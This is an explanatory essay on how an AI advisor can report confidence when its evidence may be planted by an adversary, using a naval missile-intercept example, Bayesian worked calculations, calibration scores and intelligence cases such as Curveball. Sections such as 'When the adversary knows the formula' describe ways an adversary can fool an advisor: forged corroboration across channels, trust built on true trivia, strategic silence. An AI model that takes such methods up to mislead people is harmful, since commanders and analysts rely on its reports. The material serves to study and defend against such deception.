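# How AI advisors should communicate uncertainty when they suspect adversarial deception

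## The problem of reporting confidence in evidence that may be planted

An AI advisor is a model that assesses evidence and makes a recommendation, which a person then acts on or rejects. A good advisor also says how sure it is. This becomes difficult when the evidence may be manipulated input, meaning that an adversary has fabricated, altered, selected or arranged it to mislead. The advisor then has to work out both what to believe and what to tell the person who has to decide.

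Suppose a naval commander has supply ships due to pass a foreign port tomorrow night, and asks an AI advisor whether a mobile missile unit has moved there from its inland base. The advisor has a satellite photograph, two days old and half covered by cloud. Its main evidence is one intercepted radio message, in which someone at the port asks the unit's headquarters where to park the launchers. Taken at face value, the message is nearly conclusive. But the adversary may know that others listen to this channel, and may have planted the message to divert the ships toward the missiles' real location. The commander can reroute or hold course, and either choice could lose the ships. Armed forces already act on AI assessments. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) cites a CNN report that the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in spring 2026 after a chatbot misidentified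 materials on board.

### Likelihood, confidence and calibration

Likelihood is the probability that a claim is true, in this case that the unit is at the port. Analytic confidence is how sound the basis for that judgement is, given its sources, reasoning and gaps. An advisor might put the likelihood at 70% after weighing a dozen independent sightings, or because one striking message and one poor photograph happen to balance out at that figure. A single new fact could overturn the second judgement.

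Stated confidence is the degree of certainty a model expresses in its output, in words or as a number. It need not match anything inside the model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes it from the probabilities a language model assigns to each fragment of text it generates, and notes that either signal can be reliable while the other is not. The commander sees only the text, which can be ambiguous. For example, "low confidence that the unit has moved" might mean that the unit probably has not moved, or that it probably has but the judgement rests on one message.

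A hedge is wording that signals doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". It carries information only if the advisor sometimes leaves it off.

An advisor is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that claims it gives 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time. Calibration describes a set of answers rather than any single one. If an advisor gives 80% confidence that a unit is at a port and the unit turns out to be inland, that alone does not show that the advisor is poorly calibrated, since one in five such claims should be false.

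Researchers score stated confidence in several ways, and two of the scores matter most for what follows. The Brier score is the average squared distance between each forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Expected calibration error sorts the forecasts into bins of similar confidence. In each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between the average confidence and the fraction of claims that were true, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts:

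$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and calibration error. Suppose two advisors answer five questions like the commander's, where the unit had moved in four cases and stayed in one. Advisor A gives 80% every time. Its forecasts miss by 0.2 on the four true claims and by 0.8 on the false one, so its Brier score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. All five forecasts fall in one bin, where average confidence is 80% and 80% of the claims are true, so its calibration error is zero. Advisor B gives 95% to the four true claims and 20% to the false one. Its Brier score is (4 × 0.0025 + 0.04) / 5 = 0.01, and its calibration error is 4/5 × 0.05 + 1/5 × 0.20 = 0.08.

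A commander would rather have Advisor B, but Advisor A has the lower calibration error because it always repeats the overall rate at which such claims are true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out this loophole, which the Brier score closes. Calibration error also depends on how forecasts are binned. If all of Advisor B's forecasts go in one wide bin, its calibration error also drops to zero, because its average forecast of 80% equals the share of claims that were true. Five forecasts are far too few for a real estimate, but binning can still change the result with more data. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's calibration error on a standard multiple-choice test differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 bins and 20.

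Buyers of an AI advisor may not even get these imperfect numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases and found that none reported calibration.

### Why a deceiver is different from noise

Most uncertainty arises without anyone intending to deceive. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, had an approaching aircraft on radar. Its transponder identified it as a commercial flight, but officers reported that it was descending toward the ship to attack. The crew fired and killed all 290 people aboard an Iranian airliner. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report for the US Department of Energy, opens with this case. It then makes the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the data that nobody can remove, and epistemic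 uncertainty, which comes from gaps in knowledge that more information could fill. Nobody had arranged the conflicting signals aboard the Vincennes to get a missile fired, so examining them for longer would probably have helped.

When someone is planting evidence, looking longer may only turn up more of it. *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a U.S. Army field manual for officers who plan deceptions, states that deception generally gets harder as the target gains more channels for checking the story, but that the target is more likely to believe the story when the deceiver controls more of those channels. If one message reports a move to the port and a second confirms it, the second adds little evidence if the same person wrote both.

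A deceiver can also imitate noise. In February 1942, three German warships escaped from Brest under cover of radar jamming. The jamming should have alerted the British at once, but the Germans had jammed the radar sites at the same time every day until British operators attributed the interference to the atmosphere.

The main difference between a deceiver and bad weather is that the deceiver can watch the response and adjust. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) gives a first-hand account from a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. On the night of 5 January 2025, the Ukrainians did not know who held a certain trench, but they knew the Russians were listening to their radio. Maurin called the command centre, pretending to be in the trench and in need of help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to search the trench, apparently with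 a prisoner. The fake message had misled the Russians, and their reaction revealed who held the trench. Maurin has since founded a company that makes decoys and so has a stake in the subject, but the Army manual also teaches planners to measure the enemy's reaction and then continue, adjust or end the deception. If the commander's ships change course an hour after the intercept, whoever planted it learns that the channel works.

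Mathematicians study a simplified form of this contest. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) describes the sequential calibration problem, in which a forecaster and an adversary play for $T$ rounds. In each round, the forecaster picks a probability of, say, rain while the adversary decides whether it rains, and then both see the result. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) distinguishes an oblivious adversary, which cannot use the forecasts, from an adaptive one, which can use the full history of forecasts and outcomes. Noise resembles an oblivious adversary because it does not respond to the forecasts.

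A forecaster that follows a deterministic rule cannot stay calibrated against an adaptive adversary that knows the rule. Suppose the adversary controls the weather. It keeps the day dry whenever the rule is about to give a 50% or higher chance of rain, and makes it rain otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) states the general result that calibration is impossible if the forecaster does not randomize, or if the adversary can also see the randomization.

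A forecaster that randomizes in secret can do much better. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that its total calibration error over $T$ rounds need grow no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the average error per round shrinks toward zero. Calibration is therefore possible in principle even against an adversary, but the guarantee requires many rounds, with the truth revealed after each. The commander's advisor answers once, may wait months to learn where the unit was, and would struggle to defend a likelihood chosen partly at random. Gupta and Ramdas show that a forecaster can stay calibrated without randomizing if it may give two probabilities instead of one and is scored on whichever is closer to the outcome. The two probabilities are close together and the setting is artificial, but the result suggests that the adversary partly exploits the requirement to give a single number.

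### Calibration on ordinary data does not carry over

An advisor's calibration is established on a set of past cases. In cases like those, claims it gave 80% came true about 80% of the time. An adversary who selects the new cases has no reason to keep the same mix. Suppose that in each of the next five questions the unit has stayed inland, and that four of the intercepts are forgeries good enough that each advisor responds exactly as it would to a genuine one.

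| Advisor and its five forecasts | Ordinary cases, four claims true | Manipulated cases, no claim true |
|---|---|---|
| A: 80% every time | Brier 0.16, calibration error 0 | Brier 0.64, calibration error 0.80 |
| B: 95% four times, 20% once | Brier 0.01, calibration error 0.08 | Brier 0.73, calibration error 0.80 |

Neither advisor has changed its behaviour. Advisor B, which is better on ordinary cases, now has the worse Brier score because it had learned to respond strongly to the kind of message the adversary forged.

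*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models built to make quick decisions with a probability attached. Their mean calibration error rose from 2.6% on clean inputs to about 36% when the researchers planted false claims in the inputs. These models answer without writing out any reasoning, so the size of the increase may not hold for an advisor that deliberates. But the result shows that a model can be very well calibrated on clean data and still be very poorly calibrated under attack. Checking that the answers stay correct is not enough either. *CalCErt* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, observes that a model under attack may remain correct while its confidence becomes arbitrarily too high or too low.

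### The two errors an adversary can want

One aim of deception is to make the target believe a falsehood. The Army manual calls this ambiguity-decreasing deception, which leaves the enemy commander "especially certain and very wrong". The standard method is to strengthen a belief the target already holds. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies knew that Hitler and his senior advisors expected the invasion near Calais, and they reinforced that expectation. In the port example, the forged message that sends the ships the wrong way is this kind of deception.

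The manual gives equal weight to the opposite aim, ambiguity-increasing deception, which offers the target several plausible stories so that the decision comes too late or never. In this case the missiles really are at the port and the intercept is genuine, but the adversary wants it to look planted. A few clumsy forgeries on the same channel might be enough. Doubt can do this damage even when nobody intends it. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft came down in Belgium with officers carrying the actual plans of attack on Holland and Belgium. The Belgian authorities decided that nobody could be so careless and took the papers for a deception.

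According to the manual, planners often use deception that creates confusion against commanders who avoid risk, and deception that creates false certainty often works against strong-minded ones. The same reasoning would apply to an AI advisor with known habits. An adversary could forge strong evidence if the advisor takes such evidence at face value, or plant signs of tampering if the advisor backs away as soon as it sees them. Greater caution across the board therefore doesn't solve the problem, because it protects against false certainty but makes the advisor easier to paralyze.

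Military leaders worry that deception will lead people to distrust genuine information as well as believe false information. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* reports a speech in Honolulu by Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command. Bradley said that hostile actors with simple AI tools are undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information, and that this will hamper operations and the country's ability to unite against an attack. He also described work across the government to protect its data from the attacks he expects from AI agents. A US counter-intelligence official, whom the article does not name, went further and predicted that every source of information will become increasingly suspect. Both officials have a professional interest in the threat, and their warnings come without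 measurements. If they are right, though, an adversary may benefit from doubt without forging any particular piece of evidence.

### Five ways to report a suspicion

Suppose the advisor would put the likelihood that the unit has moved at 90% if it knew the message was genuine, and at 30% if it knew the message was a plant. It has some reason to suspect a plant, and no proof. It could then report in any of these ways:

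- One lowered number: "70% likely that the unit has moved." How far suspicion should pull the figure down is a matter of arithmetic. The commander cannot tell from the result whether the evidence is mediocre or is excellent but possibly fake.
- A verbal hedge: "The unit has probably moved, though I can't be certain." The commander learns that there is doubt, but not how much or about what.
- A separate warning: "90% likely. Caution: the intercepted message may be a deliberate plant." The cause of the doubt is now plain, and the commander has to work out what it does to the 90%.
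- A conditional report: "If the message is genuine, 90%; if it is not, 30%." This shows how much hangs on the one message and makes its authenticity the obvious thing to check. It is also longer, and unless the advisor adds how probable a plant is, the commander has two numbers and no way to choose between them.
- Declining to judge: "I can't assess this, because the main source may be compromised." No forged message can produce false certainty this way, but an adversary who wanted delay has got it.

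Which of these works best depends as much on the reader as on the logic. In July 2025, Dreslin and Baweja wrote that it was still unclear how analysts interpret and respond to the uncertainty an AI model expresses. To find out, they proposed interviewing analysts at four US national laboratories, but they had not yet begun the interviews.

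## How suspected deception changes a probability: a worked example

The advisor can use probability theory to calculate how far a suspicion should lower the commander's figure, if it can estimate a few probabilities. Suppose that before the intercept arrives, the advisor thinks there is a 30% probability that the missile unit has moved to the port. This prior rests on the poor photograph and on how often such units move. A genuine channel would carry a message like this one with probability p = 0.9 if the unit had moved and q = 0.1 if it had not. q is above zero because a clerk might be planning an exercise or asking about other launchers.

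The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. The prior odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43, so the updated odds are about 3.86, or a probability of 79%. If nobody suspected that the evidence was planted, the advisor would report 79%.

### Adding a deceiver

Now let d be the deception probability, the chance that an adversary controls the channel, judged before anyone reads the message. An adversary in control would send this message with probability a if the unit had moved and b if it had not. If the unit has moved, the message can reach the advisor in two ways. Either the channel is genuine and carries it, which has probability (1−d)p, or the adversary controls the channel and sends it, which has probability d·a. The same reasoning applies if the unit has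 not moved, with q and b in place of p and a. Dividing one total by the other gives the likelihood ratio under suspicion:

$$LR = \frac{(1-d)\,p + d\,a}{(1-d)\,q + d\,b}$$

This assumes that the adversary is no more likely to control the channel when the unit has moved than when it has not.

Suppose the adversary wants to keep the ships away from the port whatever is there, and so would send the message whether or not the unit has moved. Then a = b = 1. A 30% suspicion of deception (d = 0.3) now removes most of the message's value as evidence. The ratio is 0.93/0.37, or about 2.5, and the probability that the unit has moved is 52%.

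Counting cases shows why. Imagine 1,000 nights like this one:

| Situation | Nights | Nights with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Unit moved, channel genuine | 210 | 189 |
| Unit not moved, channel genuine | 490 | 49 |
| Unit moved, adversary controls channel | 90 | 90 |
| Unit not moved, adversary controls channel | 210 | 210 |

The message arrives on 538 nights, and the unit is at the port on 279 of them, or 52%. The adversary controls the channel on 300 of the 538, or 56%. So the message raises the probability of deception from 30% to 56%, because a deceiver always sends it and a genuine channel carries it on only about a third of nights.

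The probability is 79% if the message is genuine and 30% if it is a plant. The second figure equals the prior because the adversary would send the message regardless of the truth. Averaging the two figures with the updated weights, 44% for genuine and 56% for a plant, gives 52%. An easy mistake is to use the old weights, 70% and 30%, which give 65%.

Noor and Yang (2026) derive the same formula from axioms in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. They start with axioms that together characterize a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule and takes a source's description at face value, then drop only the axiom under which only the ratio of p to q matters. A reasoner who satisfies the remaining axioms still applies Bayes' rule, but to a mixture of the source as described and some other way the message might have arisen. This reasoner can therefore discount a suspect source and still update rationally,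 but must change the weights on the two explanations when the message arrives.

### Why a more striking message may not help

With a = b = 1, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/d. At d = 0.3 the maximum is 3.3, which would raise the commander's probability from 30% to 59%. Even an intercept that named the unit and gave the coordinates of every launcher could not raise it above 59%, because a deceiver could include those details too.

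DNA evidence has a similar ceiling. A laboratory might report that a match is 5.5 million times more probable if the suspect left the sample than if a stranger did. Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2020) point out that such a figure leaves out contamination and mislabelled samples, which a US presidential advisory council judged far more likely than a chance match. Suppose one test in a thousand goes wrong in a way that always produces a match. The formula then gives a ratio of about 1,000 for the reported 5.5 million and about 850 for a reported 5,500, so making the match a thousand times stronger adds very little. In two experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues gave some participants a ratio of either 5,500 or 5.5 million. These participants concluded more often than those given no ratio that the suspect was the source of the DNA and guilty of the crime.

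An advisor should be more suspicious of a message that genuine sources rarely send. Suppose genuine operators almost never discuss launchers on an open channel, so that p = 0.09 and q = 0.01. The ratio is still nine, so an advisor with no suspicions would still report 79%. At d = 0.3, however, the reported probability is only 34%, and the probability of deception rises to 93%. Noor and Yang illustrate this with a text message asking for money, which is worrying from a relative but looks like a scam from an acquaintance. To make this correction, an advisor needs to know how often genuine sources send such messages, as well as how diagnostic a genuine one would be.

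In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), Schum and Martin found the same sensitivity in courtroom evidence. They distinguish an event from a witness's testimony that it happened, and derive likelihood ratios for the testimony. These ratios depend on both how rare the event is and how strongly it points to guilt. In general, the rarer the event, the more credible the witness has to be.

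### When a message counts against itself

So far the deceiver has sent the message regardless of the truth. Another kind of deceiver knows where the unit is and always lies, so a = 0 and b = 1. At d = 0.3 the message still slightly favours a move, with a probability of 42%. At d = 0.8 the probability falls to 9%, well below the prior, so the message is now evidence that the unit stayed inland. The direction changes where d/(1−d) = (p−q)/(b−a), which is a deception probability of 44%.

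The advisor therefore needs a view of the deceiver's aim. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* (Osimani and Landes, 2022) describes very different ways that researchers have modeled unreliable sources. Some models treat an unreliable source as a randomizer, whose reports are unrelated to the truth. In others, the source always gives a positive report, or it can be anything from fully reliable to a systematic liar. A message is evidence against a claim only if the source is more likely to send it when the claim is false than when it is true.

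Reversal is risky in practice because the advisor has to be confident both that it faces a deceiver and that the deceiver is lying on this occasion. An adversary who expects disbelief can send the truth, which is the case a = 1 and b = 0. An advisor that assumed a systematic liar would then report 9% even though the missiles were at the port.

### A second message that agrees

A second intercept arrives, reporting that the launchers are being fuelled at the port. Give it the same values of p and q, and assume that errors on a genuine channel are independent of each other. How much the second message adds depends on who might be behind it:

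| Matching messages | No deception | Each channel has its own 30% risk | One deceiver may control all channels (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 97% | 73% | 55% |
| 3 | over 99% | 87% | 54% |
| 10 | over 99% | over 99% | 44% |

If the channels carry separate risks of deception, the advisor multiplies the two ratios. If one deceiver may control both channels, the advisor has to apply the suspicion once to the pair, which gives a combined ratio of (0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3)/(0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3), or about 2.8. The second message then raises the probability by only three percentage points.

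In the last column, further agreement eventually lowers the likelihood. Even if the unit had moved, a genuine channel would fail to carry one message in ten, so ten matching messages out of ten would be somewhat lucky, whereas a deceiver would produce them every time. After ten matching messages, the probability of deception is 80%.

Bovens and Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) that a second source is sometimes worth less than a second report from the same source. In their model, a source is either perfect or a randomizer that gives a positive report with probability a. Two sources confirm a claim more strongly than one source reporting twice only when (1−a)d is below 0.5, where d is now the chance that a source is a randomizer. If d = 0.8 and a = 0.1, with the same 30% prior, two positive reports from one source give 92%, while one each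 from two sources give 84%. A randomizer would rarely give two positive reports, so getting both from one source suggests that the source is not a randomizer.

A deceiver has no such difficulty staying consistent. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that real sources usually fail through systematic bias. Consulting them is like running the same statistical command twice on the same data, where the second result matches the first even if both are misleading. When Claveau replaces randomizers with biased sources, two fully independent sources always support a hypothesis more strongly than one, although the advantage need not grow steadily at intermediate degrees of independence. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, also by Osimani and Landes, adds that Bovens and Hartmann's model cannot treat a long run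 of agreement as too good to be true, because it leaves out both systematic bias and the ordinary errors of good instruments. Claveau's assumption fits planted intercepts better, so the advisor should ask whether one adversary could have written both messages before counting them as two.

That may be hard to establish. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, observe that sources may agree because they share evidence, have talked to each other or have similar training. These causes can look identical in any one case but call for different adjustments. Bayesian networks, the diagrams that researchers use for such calculations, handle a few sources well, but Pilditch and colleagues argue that current versions cannot represent even a small social network whose sources also talk to each other.

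People also find this kind of reasoning difficult. Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, asked 180 people in the UK to judge whether a suspect was a mob hitman, starting from a 10% chance. Two police inspectors each said whether he was. Honest inspectors were right 95% of the time, but there was a 10% chance that both worked for the mob, knew the truth and always lied. If both call the suspect a hitman, Bayes' rule gives only a 47% chance that they are right and a 52% chance that they are corrupt. If both clear him, the chance of corruption should drop to about 1%, yet participants raised it. If they contradict each other, the chance of corruption should be zero, since corrupt inspectors would tell the same lie, but the average answer was 25%. Participants judged the direction of change much better once a forensic expert and an eyewitness had given independent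 reports.

### Evidence the adversary does not control

Independent evidence changes both the likelihood of a move and the probability of deception. Suppose the commander sends a drone over the port by a route the adversary cannot influence. The drone has an 80% chance of reporting launchers if they are there and a 10% chance if they are not. If it reports launchers, the likelihood of a move rises from 52% to 90%, and the probability that the first intercept was a plant falls from 56% to 37%. If it finds nothing, the likelihood of a move falls to 19% and the probability of a plant rises to 72%.

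The empty port in that second case is negative evidence, the absence of something that should be there if the claim is true. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, reports that adding negative evidence to positive observations improved the models' performance. Checking for negative evidence also makes deception harder, because a radio message is easier to forge than the vehicles, tracks and crews that should accompany it.

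An oddity in the evidence need not mean deception. Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, adapted a standard method for comparing hypotheses so that analysts assess anomalies from sensors, collection and processing separately from anomalies due to deception. If the intercept's time stamp is wrong, for example, the cause could be a faulty clock or a careless forger. An advisor that attributes every oddity to deception will overestimate d. Stech and Elsässer also pass on advice to plan operations as experiments that force the enemy to reveal more. The commander might order a few ships to turn early and watch what the channel carries next.

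### One number, a range or a conditional report

On these assumptions, 52% is the correct likelihood. The advisor would also reach 52% if it fully trusted a much weaker message, one only 2.5 times as probable if the unit had moved as if it had not. The commander should treat the two cases differently. Suppose rerouting by mistake would be as bad as holding course by mistake, so the commander should reroute when the likelihood is above 50%. Acting on 52%, the commander reroutes and has a 48% chance of being wrong. If a quick check could show for certain whether the intercept was genuine, the commander would reroute if it was (79%) and hold course if it was not (30%), and the chance of a mistake would fall to 26%. The same check would not help with the weaker message, because the advisor already trusts it fully.

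Forensic experts often report the likelihood ratio instead and leave the prior to the court. An advisor could likewise tell the commander that the message is 2.5 times more probable if the unit has moved than if it has not. This helps if the commander has private information about the unit. But the 2.5 already reflects the advisor's suspicion, which the commander may not share. *Response to "Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Evidence"* (2018), part of a dispute over this practice, notes that all parties agree a decision maker should not accept an expert's ratio without further consideration.

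If the advisor can't settle on a value of d, it can report a range. As d falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the likelihood rises from 43% to 67%. The width of this range shows how sensitive the answer is to the suspicion, and a commander might take it as a rough guide to analytic confidence. But the commander can't tell from the range alone that suspected deception is the cause of the uncertainty. The range may also look more complete than it is, because both ends use the same prior and the same assumptions about what a deceiver would do.

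A conditional report separates the cases. In full it has three numbers: the likelihood if the message is genuine (79%), the likelihood if it is a plant (30%), and the updated deception probability, written d′ (56%). Together they give back the single figure:

$$P(\text{moved}\mid\text{message}) = (1-d')\times 0.79 + d'\times 0.30 = 0.52$$

If the advisor leaves out d′, a commander who remembers the original 30% suspicion will probably use that and get 65%. The estimate given for "if it is a plant" also rests on an unstated assumption. It is 30% if the deceiver would send the message whether or not it was true, but 0% if the deceiver always lies. The number of cases to report grows quickly, since two separately suspect channels produce four combinations of genuine and planted, and ten produce 1,024.

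Even so, some evidence supports breaking a judgement into parts. People tended to double-count a second witness to the same event when Schum and Martin asked them to weigh a body of testimony as a whole. When Schum and Martin instead asked for the component probabilities and combined them by formula, the double counting disappeared. This favours an advisor that both shows the component probabilities and combines them, since the commander may combine them badly under pressure.

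### Does the probability have to be a single number?

The value of d is usually the weakest part of the calculation, because the advisor has no record of similar cases to show that the chance of a plant is 30% rather than 20%. Defenders of imprecise probabilities argue that the advisor should keep every value of d that the evidence allows, apply Bayes' rule to each, and report the whole set of results instead of a single number. This distinguishes a 50% chance based on thousands of coin tosses from a 50% guess about a question nobody understands.

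Other formalisms leave some belief unassigned. Haenni and Hartmann apply one of these, Dempster–Shafer theory, to testimony from unreliable sources. In its simplest form, a message with a 70% chance of coming from an infallible source gives 70% support to the claim and leaves the other 30% uncommitted. This produces an interval from 70% to 100% without using a prior. The simple form suits a source that may be useless, but it cannot represent a hostile source whose message counts against the claim. Schum and Martin knew of this theory but used ordinary probability, which they believed was the only system flexible enough to capture the subtleties of evidence.

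The practical objection to any range is that the commander must still choose. With a break-even point of 50%, a range from 43% to 67% could justify either choice. The commander could cautiously pick the option with the smaller worst-case chance of error. Holding course has up to a 67% chance of being wrong and rerouting up to 57%, so the commander would reroute. But when the two mistakes are equally bad, this rule always gives the same answer as acting on the midpoint of the range, here 55%, so the commander is in effect using a single number that nobody has justified.

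Giving a range also means choosing endpoints, which need as much justification as a single value would. If d could be anything from 0 to 1 and the deceiver could be following any strategy, the only justifiable range is 0% to 100%.

For a single message, only the average value of d matters to the likelihood, because d enters the top and bottom of the formula linearly. An advisor that thinks d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 should report the same 52% as one that is sure d is 0.3. A defender of imprecise probabilities can reply that the advisor has no grounds for "equally likely" either, and the arithmetic does not refute that. But an advisor willing to average over its doubts can always produce a number for the decision. The range is still useful because it indicates how far the number could move if the commander learned more about the channel.

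### When the adversary knows the formula

An adversary who learns how the advisor discounts evidence can exploit the method. If the advisor treats the 30% risk as separate for each channel, the adversary can send the same story through three channels that seem unrelated. The advisor will then report 87% when it should report 54%. *From Unreliable Sources*, a paper on intelligence analysis, warns that adversaries do this by creating many equally unreliable sources that seem to confirm one another. It recommends tracing each report toward its origin and looking for points where the sources could have exchanged information before treating their agreement as evidence.

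The same paper describes an attack on track records, in which an adversary sends many true but unimportant reports and then one damaging lie. An advisor that scores sources by the share of their reports that proved true will trust this source completely when the lie arrives. The formula suggests that a true report should instead lower d only if an honest source is more likely than a deceiver to send it. Patient deceivers send true trivia as readily as anyone, so a long run of it should leave d about where it started.

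An adversary can also deceive the advisor by sending nothing. If the advisor assumes that a deceiver would always send the message, it must conclude from silence that the channel is genuine, and its probability of a move drops from 30% to 5%. An adversary who controls the channel and really has moved the missiles to the port therefore only needs to keep the radio quiet. If the advisor instead assumes that a deceiver sends the message half the time, whether or not the unit has moved, the probability of a move is 11% after silence and 60% after a message. The advisor is then slightly harder to fool with silence and slightly easier to fool with a forged message.

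Clumsy forgeries that make a genuine channel look compromised raise d. If d rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the likelihood falls from 67% to 43%, and the commander stays on course toward the missiles.

Noor and Yang assume that the deceiver's behaviour and the source's credibility stay the same across the set of possible announcements, and they note that both may change if the sender chooses its announcements strategically. So in the port example, a, b and d describe the adversary's habits before it has studied the advisor, and the advisor has to re-estimate them once it has reason to think the adversary has adapted.

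## Curveball and Nosenko: one source believed too readily, one doubted too long

Intelligence services have to estimate the probability of deception from what they know about a source, and the CIA has made serious mistakes in both directions. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it trusted Curveball, an engineer who had made up his reports. In the 1960s it imprisoned Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector whom it later judged genuine.

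### Curveball: one man behind a confident estimate

In early 2000, US agencies began receiving reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, whom they later codenamed Curveball. He said Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for the weapons after the invasion, he described seven production units and said three had already begun making agent. He also claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident at one site killed 12 workers.

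In *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), a US presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that no American agency had vetted Curveball. The German service that questioned him refused the Americans direct access and passed its results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's human intelligence arm. That service sent out almost 100 reports but saw its job as only passing information along. Its officials thought that if analysts found a report credible, that validated the source. The analysts could only check whether the story was consistent and technically plausible, and they decided that it was.

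As the reports accumulated, the official wording became steadily more certain:

| Date | Who was writing or speaking | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | US intelligence agencies | Iraq "could" have biological weapons |
| December 2000 | US intelligence agencies | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, which they "cannot confirm" |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
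| September 2002 | George Tenet, head of the CIA | "we know" Iraq has mobile production units |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons |

The evidence changed much less than the wording. Three other people each supplied one report about mobile facilities. One recanted after the war. Defense HUMINT had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, so analysts were using it again by July. The estimate nevertheless attributed the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. It also called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant only that his designs were technically plausible.

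After the war, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995 and that he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reporting that May. It found no sign that anyone had directed him and guessed that he had wanted asylum. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

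The analysts were alert to deception, but they were looking for it from the Iraqi government. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trailers supposedly used. Analysts dismissed this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool satellite surveillance. They also took years of fruitless UN searches as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden. Iraq had concealed weapons programmes before 1991, and the analysts did not want to be deceived again.

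Iraqi deception could explain the wall, but the analysts also needed to compare how probable the wall was if Curveball was telling the truth and if he was lying. Suppose that a real laboratory had a 5% chance of having a fake wall across its entrance, and that a site described by a fabricator had a 50% chance of having a wall somewhere that contradicted the story. The wall would then be ten times more probable if Curveball was lying.

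### Where the doubts stopped

The first doubts came in May 2000, when a Defense Department officer attached to the CIA met Curveball and found him badly hungover and speaking excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the Germans were reporting that he was "out of control". In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that much of his reporting was probably true but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. CIA analysts knew of these concerns and still trusted him.

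That autumn a German official warned a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and added that the German service would deny this if asked. The division chief says he passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the estimate had plenty of other support. He knew about the doubts but not how much the estimate depended on Curveball, and the estimate's readers were unaware of both.

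The argument came to a head at a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002. An officer from the same division argued that nobody had vetted Curveball and that his reporting had fallen off once he had the equivalent of a green card. A weapons analyst replied that the reporting was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. An aide to the CIA's deputy director sided with the analyst, and the next day drafted a memorandum listing five reasons to believe Curveball. One was that US contractors had confirmed or replicated his design. According to a report by the Federation of American Scientists, the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later investigated this claim and concluded that nothing had been replicated. Apparently there were only drawings. Near the end of the memorandum, the aide noted that the German service "may now be downgrading" its view of the source.

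On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. He had spent days removing doubtful material from the speech, but the commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told him about the doubts about Curveball. The division chief says he warned both Tenet and the deputy director, John McLaughlin, but both deny it. The commission could not fully settle the dispute, but it observed that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when officials put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy.

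Five German officials later gave a blunter account to Drogin and Goetz of the *Los Angeles Times*, saying they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. These officials had their own reputations to protect, however, and their service had agreed in December 2002 to the public use of his information. According to the *Los Angeles Times*' "Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'" (2005), CIA analysts who argued after the war that the agency should admit it had been duped were forced out of their jobs.

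The two failures were a bad judgement and a warning that never reached Powell. The commission considered the judgement more fundamental. It doubted that so broad a conclusion should have rested almost entirely on one man whom US intelligence had never had direct access to, even if nothing had counted against him. The commission had good reason for this ranking, because a warning to Powell might have saved the speech but would have left the estimate unsound. An estimate that stated its basis plainly would have alerted Powell before he needed a private warning.

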